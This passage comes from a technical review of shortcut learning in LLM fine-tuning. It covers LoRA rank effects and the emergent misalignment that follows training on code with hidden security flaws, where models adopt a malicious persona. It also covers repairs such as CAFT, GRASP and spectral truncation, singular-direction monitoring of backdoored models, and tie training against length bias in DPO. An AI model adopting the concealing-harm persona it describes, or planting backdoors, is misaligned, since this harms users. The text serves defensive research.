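The shortcut may also come from the original model, and fine-tuning is then meant to remove it. In *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B on harmless replacements for toxic or stereotyped completions about gender and sexuality. Full fine-tuning removed most of the toxic behaviour, but low-rank adapters left most of it in place.

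In a second experiment, they made one group rarer in the training data for sentiment classification. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group accuracy for one of the two reported mixtures.

| Model and dataset | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IMDb | 7.8 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 11.5 | 10.1 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
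| OPT-1.3B, SST-2 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

GPT-2 performed worse on the minority group at low ranks, but rank made little difference for OPT. The table omits OPT's results on IMDb because the paper gives identical figures for both mixtures, which looks like a copying error.

Das and colleagues attribute the effect to how far each model moves from the original. The output probabilities changed more as the rank rose, and most with full fine-tuning. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* cites similar evidence that adapters change a model's output probabilities less than full fine-tuning does and cause less forgetting. A low rank may therefore preserve old shortcuts along with useful abilities.

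Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, found that adapters were not consistently less fair than full fine-tuning. They compared accuracy across groups in hate speech detection and face classification, using models of up to seven billion parameters and five runs per setting. Adapters looked less fair on one small image model, but the difference disappeared with a stronger one. Rank had little effect once it was high enough for the task. When the training data contained stereotyped translations, the models learned the stereotypes with either method, though Llama-2 learned fewer with an adapter.

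The two studies may disagree because Ding and colleagues compared adapters that matched full fine-tuning in overall accuracy, raising the rank where necessary. If an adapter has not learned the task well, its accuracy is likely to fall first on the rare group, so comparing such adapters across ranks partly measures how complete their training is.

### Adapters against full fine-tuning in 2026

The learning rate can have the same effect. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained two 400-million-parameter models to recognise unsafe prompts, using rank-16 adapters or full fine-tuning and up to 15 runs per setting. One model was an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once, and the other was a decoder, which reads from left to right and can write text. At conventional learning rates, the encoder scored 82.6% with an adapter and 84.6% with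 full fine-tuning. After the same search for the best learning rate for both methods, the scores were 84.4% and 84.1%. Most of the change came from the adapter, whose best learning rate was a quarter of the conventional one.

They also tested harmless prompts with alarming words that point to the wrong answer. The table shows how many of these prompts each model flagged as unsafe.

| Model and answer | Adapter | Full fine-tuning |
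|---|---|---|
| Encoder, label only | 37.9% | 27.1% |
| Decoder, label only | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| Decoder, one-word verdict | 66.0% | 45.7% |
| Decoder, verdict and a reason | 29.1% | 34.2% |

Adapters did worse in three of the four comparisons, but these runs used the conventional learning rates, so tuning might narrow the difference. Changing the training target had a larger effect. Training the decoder to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict cut false alarms with an adapter by more than half and raised the share of toxic prompts it caught from 81.8% to 88.4%. The verdict comes first, so a team can stop the model there and avoid extra computation per query. But an untrained 8-billion-parameter model with a suitable prompt flagged only 2.6% of the harmless prompts, so switching models would have helped more than any choice of adapter.

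Full fine-tuning doesn't reliably prevent shortcuts either. In the stray-token experiments, accuracy on marked and clean film reviews differed by 14.8 points for a fully fine-tuned OpenELM model with 3 billion parameters and by 1.5 points for the version with 270 million.

### Choosing a rank

No single rank is safest, so a team should try at least two or three, such as 4, 16 and 64, and tune the learning rate for each. It should also check how its software scales the adapter's output. Alderete and colleagues cite evidence that the usual scaling, which divides by the rank, weakens the gradients at high rank, so an apparent effect of rank can come from a lower effective learning rate.

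For each run, the team should measure the group gap and the accuracy on each group. In the date example, this means testing positive and negative reviews with a date added to both. A test set in which dates appear only on positive reviews would reward the shortcut. If the team picks the rank with the smallest gap, it should measure that gap again on new examples.

Testing three ranks at three learning rates takes nine runs, which raises the break-even point calculated earlier for an adapter from about 20,000 queries to 180,000. A team that can't do that many runs could start with rank 16 and tune only the learning rate, then try a higher rank if the model is still weak on examples without the cue. If the model does well on those examples but still follows the cue, a higher rank is unlikely to help, and the team should change the data or edit the update itself. *Unsupervised Identification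 and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes the second approach, treating the update as the sum of a task part and a shortcut part.

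## Removing the shortcut from a fine-tuning update

The weight update ΔW contains everything that fine-tuning changed, useful or not. If the shortcut occupied a separate part of the update, a team could remove that part and keep the rest without collecting or rewriting data. Two methods from 2026 attempt this. GRASP blocks the largest component of the update, while spectral truncation keeps the largest components and discards the small ones. Although these edits are nearly opposite, both papers report less reliance on shortcuts with little loss in task performance.

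### Splitting an update into directions

Both methods use the *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Take a 2 by 2 update with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). With semicolons between rows, its decomposition is

[3, 1; 1, 3] = [2, 2; 2, 2] + [1, −1; −1, 1].

The first piece turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 4) and ignores the input (1, −1). The second turns (1, −1) into (2, −2) and ignores (1, 1). Each piece therefore works like a rank-1 adapter, with one input direction and one output direction. The factors by which they stretch their inputs, 4 and 2, are the *singular values*. In general,

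ΔW = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …,

where *v*ᵢ is an input direction, *u*ᵢ an output direction, and the singular values *σ*ᵢ run from largest to smallest. Their squares add up to the sum of the squared entries (16 + 4 = 20 in the example), so the first piece holds 80% of the update's squared size.

A rank-32 adapter's update to each weight matrix has at most 32 non-zero singular values, while full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can produce 4,096.

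### Emergent misalignment as a shortcut

GRASP's main test case is a failure called *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 pieces of code with undisclosed security holes, and the models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the misalignment largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

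*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, the paper that introduces GRASP, treats this as shortcut learning. GPT-4o wrote the code under instructions to hide the flaws, as a malicious programmer would. Every example therefore combines a task, writing insecure code, with a persona, someone who conceals harm. A model's answer *y* to a question *x* depends on the personas *p* it might adopt:

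*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*y* | *x*, *p*) *P*(*p* | *x*), summed over personas.

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the malicious persona. Because the data contain only requests for code, nothing limits the increase to those requests. The persona serves as the cue here, although it appears in the answers rather than the input.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, also describe the persona as a shortcut that lowers the loss. After they trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code with a rank-32 adapter, 3.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. Among adapters, the rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. They attribute this to a small adapter having too few directions to learn the coding task separately, so it strengthens a persona that the model already has. When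 the training data was openly bad medical advice, however, more than a fifth of answers were misaligned with both adapter training and full fine-tuning.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the cause of emergent misalignment contested and lists alternatives to the shortcut explanation based on a persona, on the intent that the data imply, and on the training process itself. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misaligned answers were more common on questions whose internal representations lay close to the training data. They found no misalignment direction that worked across fine-tuned models, and concluded that the effect differs from a change of persona. GRASP doesn't need a universal direction, because it looks for a new one in each update. But it does need the shortcut to push the weights in the same direction in every example,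 and the link between misalignment and distance from the training data makes that less certain.

### Removing a labelled direction from the activations

*Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, acts on activations, the vectors a network computes as it processes text. It first looks for directions that represent unwanted concepts. One version uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Someone then has to inspect these directions or features and label the unwanted ones.

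During fine-tuning, CAFT removes each labelled direction *d*, a vector of length 1, from the activation *h*:

*h* ← *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*.

CAFT removes the concept only during training. The model can't use the concept to lower its loss, so training doesn't push the model to rely on it more. According to Drake and Eberstadt, CAFT cut the misalignment caused by training on insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter coding model and sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

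In two studies, removing suspect features worked better during fine-tuning than when the trained model answered. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), switching off four such features while the model answered left an unwanted behaviour at 88%. Fine-tuning the model with them switched off reduced the behaviour to zero, with only a modest loss in coding ability. Nadaf found a similar difference when he projected a persona subspace out of a 14-billion-parameter model. Doing this throughout training cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while doing it only when an already trained model answered removed about a third of the misalignment.

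With removal during training, the model also stopped following the bad advice that Nadaf's fine-tuning was supposed to teach, and its adherence fell from 90% to zero. Adherence and misalignment were both measured from the same alignment scores, so the two results aren't independent. They also don't show whether the projection removed a shortcut or the model's ability to play any bad character.

Steering a model away from the persona by subtracting a multiple of the direction, instead of projecting it out, can increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt did this during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter one. Random directions of the same size caused no increase.

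### GRASP, step by step

The GRASP paper objects that CAFT needs labels for a problem that nobody may have noticed yet, and that it removes a concept the original model might need for the task. GRASP takes its direction from the weight update and does not modify the activations.

First, the team fine-tunes an adapter in the ordinary way. Then it decomposes the update of each matrix, saves the first output direction *u* and the first input direction *v*, and discards the adapter. Finally, it trains a new adapter from scratch on the same data. At each step, it changes each matrix's gradient *g* to

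*g* − (*u*ᵀ*gv*) *uv*ᵀ.

In the 2 by 2 example, *u* and *v* both point along (1, 1), and every entry of *uv*ᵀ is ½. For a gradient of [5, 1; 0, 2], *u*ᵀ*gv* is 4, so the method subtracts 4 × ½ = 2 from every entry and trains on [3, −1; −2, 0]. The method doesn't change the original weights, so anything they already contain along the blocked direction remains.

The projection rules out only one of the nearly 16.8 million independent ways a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can change. For example, GRASP allows the update [1, −1; 1, −1], which writes to the same output direction as the blocked piece but responds to a different input.

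The method's guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- The shortcut pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, though the strength may vary.
- The task is varied, so its average gradient is spread over many directions of similar size. Insecure code, for instance, includes database attacks, memory errors and exposed passwords.
- The shortcut's push is much larger than the task's. The paper argues that this holds for a spurious correlation because the original model did not expect the task and the persona to go together.

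Let *S* be the average size of the shortcut's gradient, *T* the size of the task's average gradient, and *r* the number of directions over which the task is spread. The identification theorem measures how well the update's first pair of directions matches the shortcut's true pair, with 1 for a perfect match. It guarantees a match of at least

1 − 2*T*/(*S*√*r*),

minus an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. If the task's gradient is half as large as the shortcut's and spreads over 25 directions, the bound is 0.8. If the task's gradient is five times as large, the bound is −1 and guarantees nothing. A second theorem limits the harm to the task. At most about 1/√*r* of its average gradient is lost, or a fifth when *r* is 25.

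Averaged over the matrices, the first direction held about 60% of the update's squared size for medical advice and 63% for political text. The paper takes this as a sign of one dominant persona. But it gives no spectrum for a fine-tune on harmless data, and a varied task without a shortcut might also produce a large first direction.

### What GRASP achieved

The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model on insecure code and sampled 800 answers to eight general questions. The task score is the percentage of code completions that contain a vulnerability, because the fine-tuning data trains the model to write insecure code. The original model scored 39.9%.

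| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9 |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | not given | 84.8 |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | not given | 87.3 |
| Labelled direction, one pass | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8 |
| Labelled direction, two passes | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6 |
| GRASP, two passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2 |
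| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3 |

The labelled-direction rows use GRASP's projection with a direction found by comparing activations on misaligned and aligned answers. After a second pass through the data, most of the misalignment among coherent answers had returned. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) found a similar pattern when it penalised a model for strengthening features known to cause misalignment during fine-tuning. The penalty reduced misalignment by up to 95%, but it came back with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers. With GRASP, misalignment had not returned after three passes.

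The unrepaired model's two rates differ so much because most of its answers were incoherent. Both rates can be correct only if at most 43% of the 800 answers were coherent, so the 4.0% rate among coherent answers represents about 14 misaligned answers or fewer. GRASP reduced this to zero, which is an improvement, but the original problem was small.

The medical test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and one pass through 7,049 conversations with subtly wrong advice. GRASP cut misalignment on general questions from 2.7% to 0.5% and left adherence to the training style at 2.28 out of 5. A version of CAFT that used directions from the update cut misalignment to 1.3%, with higher adherence at 2.85. The two methods differ by only about six misaligned answers, which could be chance, so it is unclear which is better here.

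In the third test, the same model was fine-tuned on Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. The probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics rose by 0.137 with ordinary fine-tuning and by 0.061 with GRASP. The score for financial content was 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP, but the original model scored 1.69. On both measures, GRASP moved the model back towards its original state, and skipping the fine-tuning would have given better results.

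### Whether GRASP found the shortcut

The first direction may have carried the task, although the GRASP paper argues that it can't have because blocking it left the task score nearly intact. GRASP trains a new adapter, which can learn the task through the other 31 directions, and the adapter's score did rise from 86.2 to 92.3 with a third pass. A better test, which the paper doesn't include, would repeat the second training run with either a random direction or the second singular direction blocked instead. If those runs also stayed aligned, the benefit would come from hindering training in general.

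Nadaf's experiments give mixed evidence on this kind of repair. He projected a persona subspace found in the activations out of the weight gradients, and the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the projection. This method resembles the labelled direction in the table, which also worked poorly. In a test closer to GRASP, he found eight directions shared by the updates of three misaligned models and prevented a new fine-tuning run from writing to them. The rate fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. GRASP may have done better because it takes its directions from the same dataset and uses a separate pair for every matrix.

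Short training is another possible explanation for the labelled direction's good result after one pass. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained twelve open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Where misalignment appeared, it came late in training, and stopping before then preserved 93% of the learned task on average. The GRASP paper doesn't compare its method with an ordinary run stopped early, so the short training may have contributed more than the projection.

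The two smaller tests were also short. With the paper's batch size of 32, one pass through the Reddit posts takes about 106 updates, and the learning rate was rising for the first 100. These results can't show whether the political drift would return with more training.

### Cutting off the tail

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, edit the update after training. They decompose ΔW for each matrix and keep only the *k* largest singular values:

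*W*_new = *W*_original + *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + … + *σ*ₖ*u*ₖ*v*ₖᵀ.

The edit uses no data or further training. It was applied to three fully fine-tuned models, with 0.5, 1 and 7 billion parameters, on four classification tasks. The cue is again the mention of an identity group for toxic-comment detection, and word overlap for natural language inference, paraphrase detection and fact checking.

For each combination of model and task, the paper reports the largest reduction in the group gap that lowered accuracy by less than two points. Keeping between 5% and 20% of the singular values cut the gap in all twelve combinations, by 23% to 68%. The largest cut came from the smallest model on toxic comments and made the gap about three times smaller. The abstract claims a reduction of up to five times, which would require an 80% cut, but no cut in the results table is that large.

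The evaluation makes the method look better than it otherwise would because, for each case, the researchers used a test set with balanced groups to choose how much of the update to keep. That choice requires labels, even though the edit itself does not. A team without such a test set would have to guess, and the best setting varied fourfold across cases.

The accuracy limit also applies to the balanced test set. Suppose a model scores 91% when the cue is right and 71% when it is wrong, for a balanced accuracy of 81%. If truncation cuts the gap between the two scores by 68% and balanced accuracy stays the same, the scores become 84.2% and 77.8%. On ordinary inputs where the cue is right nine times in ten, accuracy falls from 89.0% to 83.6%. A model can therefore lose less than two points on the balanced set but much more in ordinary use.

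### What the controls show

Sun and Troitskii tested whether any simplification of the update would do as well. When they kept the smallest singular values instead of the largest, accuracy collapsed faster than the gap shrank. Keeping a random selection gave results in between. The outcome therefore depends on which singular values are kept as well as how many.

They also trained adapters of ranks 16 to 256 on toxic comments. At similar accuracy, the truncated models had smaller gaps than the adapters at all three model sizes, though the advantage shrank as the models grew. Some low-rank adapters had small gaps, but only because they hadn't learned the task as well. The researchers suggest that full fine-tuning can store strong task patterns in the top directions and weaker cues in the tail, whereas an adapter must fit both into the same few directions. They didn't truncate the adapters'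 own updates, so the results don't show whether truncation would help teams that train with adapters.

A simpler explanation is that truncation makes the update smaller, which moves the model back towards the original. In these fully fine-tuned models, the largest 73% to 78% of the singular values made up 90% of the update's squared size, so keeping only the top tenth discards at least a third of that size. Sun and Troitskii accept that some of the improvement may come from moving back towards the original model. Multiplying the whole update by a number below 1 would show how much, but they did not include this control, which takes almost no computation.

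The boundary case was a set of film reviews in which a fixed marker began every negative training review and no positive one. On a test set where the marker appeared equally often with both labels, the original model scored 88% and the fine-tuned model scored 51%, with a gap of 83 points. Truncating the update further raised accuracy and narrowed the gap. With 5% of the singular values left, accuracy was 87% and the gap was about 4 points.

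Sun and Troitskii predicted this pattern. They reason that when a dataset teaches only a shortcut, the whole update encodes that shortcut, so truncation can only shrink the update until it restores the original model. In such a case, discarding the fine-tuning would have been simpler and slightly more accurate.

### Top or tail

GRASP treats the largest direction in each matrix as the shortcut and the rest as mostly task, while spectral truncation treats the large directions as task and the small ones as shortcut. These assumptions are partly compatible, because GRASP singles out only one direction per matrix, while truncation keeps roughly the first 200 to 800 in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. An update could have a strong shortcut in its first direction, the task in the next few hundred and weaker shortcuts in the remainder, in which case truncation would leave the strong shortcut in place.

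This fits the idea that the position depends on how consistent the cue is. Every piece of insecure code reflects the same malicious persona, so the persona's gradients add up. Toxic-comment data contain many identity terms, each only loosely tied to the label, so their gradients partly cancel. The identification theorem allows both outcomes because it guarantees nothing when the task's gradient is much larger than the shortcut's.

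The marker experiment is evidence against this account. Every negative review had the same marker, making it a perfectly consistent cue, yet its effect almost vanished while the largest 5% of singular values were still in place. If the first direction had carried the shortcut, the effect should have survived.

The two methods may also differ because of how the models were trained. GRASP's experiments use adapters of rank 16 or 32, whose updates have few directions and are dominated by the first, whereas the broad spectra that Sun and Troitskii describe came from full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt's results on insecure code also suggest that adapter training and full fine-tuning can solve the same task differently.

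But full fine-tuning can also put unwanted behaviour among the top singular directions. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) studied models with backdoors, which are shortcuts that an attacker plants. They monitored the top 20 singular directions of selected matrices and flagged inputs that activated them unusually strongly. This caught 93% to 100% of trigger uses and falsely flagged under 1% of normal inputs, in models trained with adapters, full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The result doesn't contradict the marker experiment outright, because a direction can react to a trigger without carrying most of its effect.

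There is little evidence from multimodal models. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) examined fine-tuned versions of CLIP and found that most singular directions of the update matched the subject of the training data. For a model trained on flowers, the top directions corresponded to plants. This supports the view that the top directions encode the task, but the study didn't test for a shortcut. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that ten directions account for 60% to 70% of the variation in activations during misaligned answers. Because these directions are in activations, they don't show where a shortcut lies in the weight update.

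An experiment could settle the question by varying the kind of cue and the kind of training separately. Bad medical advice would suit the consistent cue, because it causes misalignment with both adapters and full fine-tuning, and toxic comments would supply the weak ones. After training one model in all four combinations to similar task scores, researchers could make these edits to each update without retraining:

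- remove the first direction from every matrix
- keep only the largest tenth of the singular values
- remove random pieces of the same size as the first direction
- scale the whole update down to the size of the truncated one

If removing the first direction reduced misalignment after both kinds of training but did not help with toxic comments, the consistency of the cue would explain the result. If the result depended on the kind of training, adapters would explain it. If scaling worked as well as truncation, the explanation would not need a special role for the tail.

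Counterfactual edits would give a more direct measurement than observing what happens after a cut. Let *x* and *x*′ be a layer's inputs for a text and for its edited copy. The size of direction *i*'s response to the cue is *σ*ᵢ|*v*ᵢ · (*x* − *x*′)|. Plotting this size against *i* would show where in the update the cue has its effect.

### What each method costs

GRASP takes about two fine-tuning runs, since the projection adds almost nothing to a training step. This raises the break-even point for an adapter from the earlier figure of about 20,000 queries to about 40,000. The insecure-code result took somewhat more training, with two passes for the first run, according to the paper, and three for the second.

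Truncation needs one decomposition per matrix. A standard algorithm takes about 20*n*³ operations for an *n* by *n* matrix. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the total is roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ operations, or about 0.1% of the full fine-tuning run in the earlier example. Testing several cut-offs on a labelled set will probably take more compute than the decompositions. Memory is the larger burden because the evidence covers only fully fine-tuned models, which need far more memory to train than adapters do.

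A team that already has a fully fine-tuned classifier can try truncation in an afternoon, and should compare it with scaling down the update. The results don't yet justify choosing full fine-tuning over an adapter just to make truncation possible.

For a model that writes free text, saving checkpoints and stopping early takes fewer resources than GRASP and is worth trying first. Another option is to add ordinary examples to the training data. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compared five kinds of defence. The best overall was to mix in harmless instruction data, selected because its answers had much lower probability under misaligned models than under an aligned one. A penalty for moving away from the original model also prevented misalignment, but it hindered learning when the new task differed a lot from what the model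 already did.

GRASP is a good option when the misalignment appears before the model has learned the task, or when nobody can describe the unwanted style. Its first run produces the ordinary adapter the team would have trained anyway, so the team can test that adapter before starting the second run.

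## Shortcuts in preference training and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on written answers gives a model text to imitate, but preference training shows it only which of two answers someone preferred, not why. Preferred answers tend to differ from rejected ones in several ways at once. They may be more accurate, but they may also be longer or agree more with the user. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that the preferred answer was the longer one 67.8% of the time in RLHF-V, 59.8% in VLFeedback and 31.5% in POVID, three public datasets of questions about images. Length predicts the preference in all three, although in POVID the shorter answer is usually preferred.

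A reward model *r* learns to score the preferred answer *y*_w above the rejected answer *y*_l by minimising −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). DPO trains the language model directly, by minimising

−log σ(*β*[log(*π*(*y*_w | *x*)/*π*₀(*y*_w | *x*)) − log(*π*(*y*_l | *x*)/*π*₀(*y*_l | *x*))]),

where *π* is the probability under the model in training, *π*₀ the probability under the original model, and *β* a constant that controls how far the model may move. Both losses fall when the preferred answer gains on the rejected one, whatever feature produces the gain.

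### How length gains weight

Suppose we have 100 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer is better by one quality point, and the lengths differ by one unit, say 100 words.

| | Pairs | People preferred the better answer | People preferred the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer is longer | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Better answer is shorter | 20 | 12 | 8 |

Suppose the model's score for an answer, relative to the original model, is *a* × quality + *b* × length, with *β* = 1 and both weights starting at zero. The first training step raises each weight in proportion to the average difference in that feature between preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answer is better in 84 pairs and worse in 16, so the average difference in quality is 0.68. It is longer in 80 pairs and shorter in 20, so the average difference in length is 0.60. Length therefore gains almost as much weight as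 quality.

If training continues until the loss stops falling, then *a* + *b* = ln(72/8) and *a* − *b* = ln(12/8), so *a* = 1.30 and *b* = 0.90. The model now ranks an answer above one that is half a point better but one unit shorter.

The model keeps giving weight to length because people chose the better answer 90% of the time when it was longer but only 60% of the time when it was shorter. If the two rates had been equal, length would still have gained weight in the first training steps, but further training would have removed that weight.

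### Two channels, and why more data does not help

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse this process for *log-linear* models, whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. They assume that score differences stay small, which makes the equations linear. With one quality feature *q* and one spurious feature *s*, their solution simplifies to

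*b* = (2/*β*) × (*S*_qq *μ*_s − *S*_qs *μ*_q) / (*S*_qq *S*_ss − *S*_qs²).

Here *μ* is a feature's average difference between preferred and rejected answers, and *S* is the average product of two such differences. In the example, the formula gives *b* = 0.60 instead of the exact value, 0.90, because the score differences are not very small.

The formula has two terms through which the cue can gain weight. *Mean bias* (*μ*_s) means preferred answers have more of the cue on average. *Correlation leakage* (*S*_qs) means the cue varies with quality, so some of the weight meant for quality goes to the cue. Moya and colleagues prove that if either is present, the cue "generically" has a non-zero weight at the optimum.

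That word excludes the case where quality and length rise together. In that case the leakage term is subtracted, and it cancels the mean bias exactly if quality alone explains people's choices, as with the equal rates in the example. A correlation between length and quality is therefore not enough to leave a lasting shortcut in this model. Length must also predict choices beyond what quality predicts, perhaps because raters like long answers or find quality hard to judge.

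If it does, more pairs from the same source won't help. The paper splits the error on shifted data into a part from having too few examples, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a part from the difference between training and use, which does not. A million pairs with the proportions in the table would give the same *b* as 100.

### Adding ties

*Tie training* adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in the cue and randomly labels one answer in each pair as preferred. It leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

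Random labels on tied pairs reduce the length weight *b*, because a confident mistake raises the loss more than a confident success lowers it. With *b* = 0.90, a tied pair whose lengths differ by one unit has a loss of 0.34 if the label favours the longer answer and 1.24 if it favours the shorter one. The average is 0.79, compared with 0.69 if length had no weight. Training can lower this average only by shrinking *b*, since the quality weight has no effect when the answers are equally good.

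Adding 100 such ties to the example lowers the length weight from 0.90 to 0.28 and raises the quality weight from 1.30 to 1.51, so an answer that is half a point better but one unit shorter now wins. One could instead add pairs in which the shorter answer always wins, but too many of those would teach the model to prefer short answers. Ties avoid this problem because the loss on a tie is lowest when length has zero weight.

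For log-linear models with small score differences, and under a further regularity condition, Moya and colleagues prove that ties reduce reliance on spurious features. In the simplest case, the new spurious weight is at most

*αλ* / (*αλ* + (1 − *α*)*τ*)

times the old one, where *α* is the share of ordinary pairs, and *λ* and *τ* are the average squared differences in the cue among ordinary and tied pairs. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and *τ* equals *λ*, the bound is 75%. If *τ* is five times as large, it is 37.5%. A few ties with a strong contrast can therefore do the work of many weak ones.

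The first test outside the theory used a small neural network whose inputs mixed the useful and spurious features. When the researchers reversed the spurious correlation, the network picked the better option only about 25% of the time, and enlarging the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not change this. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70%. The group gap fell from about 70 points to 45, so the network still relied substantially on the shortcut.

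In the second test, Llama-3.2-1B chose between two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which was better, while attributes such as lobby size and number of employees were only correlated with them in the training data.

| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

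Training with ties didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. It also used more data, but ties with little contrast in the spurious attributes raised accuracy on the reversed test only to 77%, so the amount of data doesn't explain the whole gain. Oddly, the model trained with ties did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed. If reliance on the cue were the only source of error, accuracy with the correlation removed should lie between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy on the reversed test. Perhaps the pairs in the test with the correlation removed were harder.

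### Where the ties come from

The hotel experiment had a formula for quality, so finding near-ties was easy. With real answers, someone has to judge whether two are equally good, and that person can rely on the same shortcut. If raters overvalue length, a long answer they rate equal to a short one is probably slightly worse, and training on the pair preserves some of the preference for length. A reply to this objection in *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better*, an online discussion of the method, concedes that ties cannot make a model's judgement better than the judgement used to select them. Ties can still remove reliance on cues that mislead quick judgements but not careful ones.

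Training on tied answers may have an advantage over counterfactual edits because nobody has to identify the spurious cue. Ties between answers that differ in many ways should reduce the model's reliance on every irrelevant feature in which they differ. The language-model experiments don't test this, because the researchers knew the spurious attributes and chose or built the ties accordingly.

Ties also vary in usefulness. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) train a model on ordinary pairs, then measure how strongly it prefers one answer in each candidate tie. They keep the ties with the strongest preferences, since training on a tie corrects nothing if the model is already indifferent. They then train a new model from the same starting point.

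With 500 ties selected in this way, accuracy under a reversed correlation was 92.1% on a hotel task, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. On a second task, where the safer of two answers usually contained more emojis, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. On the hotel task, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. Scoring a tie only requires running each answer once through the trained model and the original, but the method needs two training runs instead of one. It saves money mainly when ties are expensive to collect or check, or when a team has already trained the first model.

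*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) replaces the coin toss with a fixed rule that labels every tie against the style that ordinary pairs favour. It weights the ties so that the average style difference over all the data is zero. This removes the mean bias but leaves the leakage. In the formula above, setting *μ*_s to zero makes *b* negative whenever style and quality are positively correlated, so long training would reverse the preference. The method therefore depends on short training.

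### Whether to use preference pairs at all

Switching the training method is a less direct option. In 2025, researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from single answers marked good or bad), with spurious correlations at 10% and 90% strength. The tasks were mathematical reasoning, following instructions with explicit constraints, and answering questions about a document.

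Stronger spurious correlations usually lowered performance. DPO and KTO were relatively robust in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on tasks that depended on a complex context. The best method depended on the task and the kind of cue. This is unsurprising, since changing the loss does not remove the cue from the data. A team should choose the method that suits its task and address the correlation separately.

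### Reward models that ignore the picture

A reward model for an LMM should compare each answer with the image. Li and colleagues trained an InternVL2-8B reward model on each of the three image datasets and tested every model on all three. Average accuracy was 91.4% on new pairs from the training dataset and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on its own dataset and as low as 47.8% elsewhere, slightly worse than guessing.

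When tested on the dataset they were trained on, models that never saw an image, in training or testing, scored only 1.2 points lower on average than models that did. POVID's creators made its rejected answers by inserting invented details into good answers. These details are often irrelevant to the question, so a model can learn to reject irrelevant descriptions without checking whether they are true. The text-only models stayed accurate when the researchers balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, so length was not the main cue.

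To measure the effect, they divided each unfamiliar test set into pairs that a text-only model got right and pairs that it got wrong. The ordinary reward model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. Some of that difference would appear without any shortcut, since pairs that one model gets wrong are often hard or mislabelled, but this probably doesn't explain all 39.5 points.

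The repair trains two reward models side by side, one with images and one without. If *L* is the loss of the full model on a pair and *L*_t the loss of the text-only model, the full model trains on that pair with weight

*L*_t / (*L* + *L*_t).

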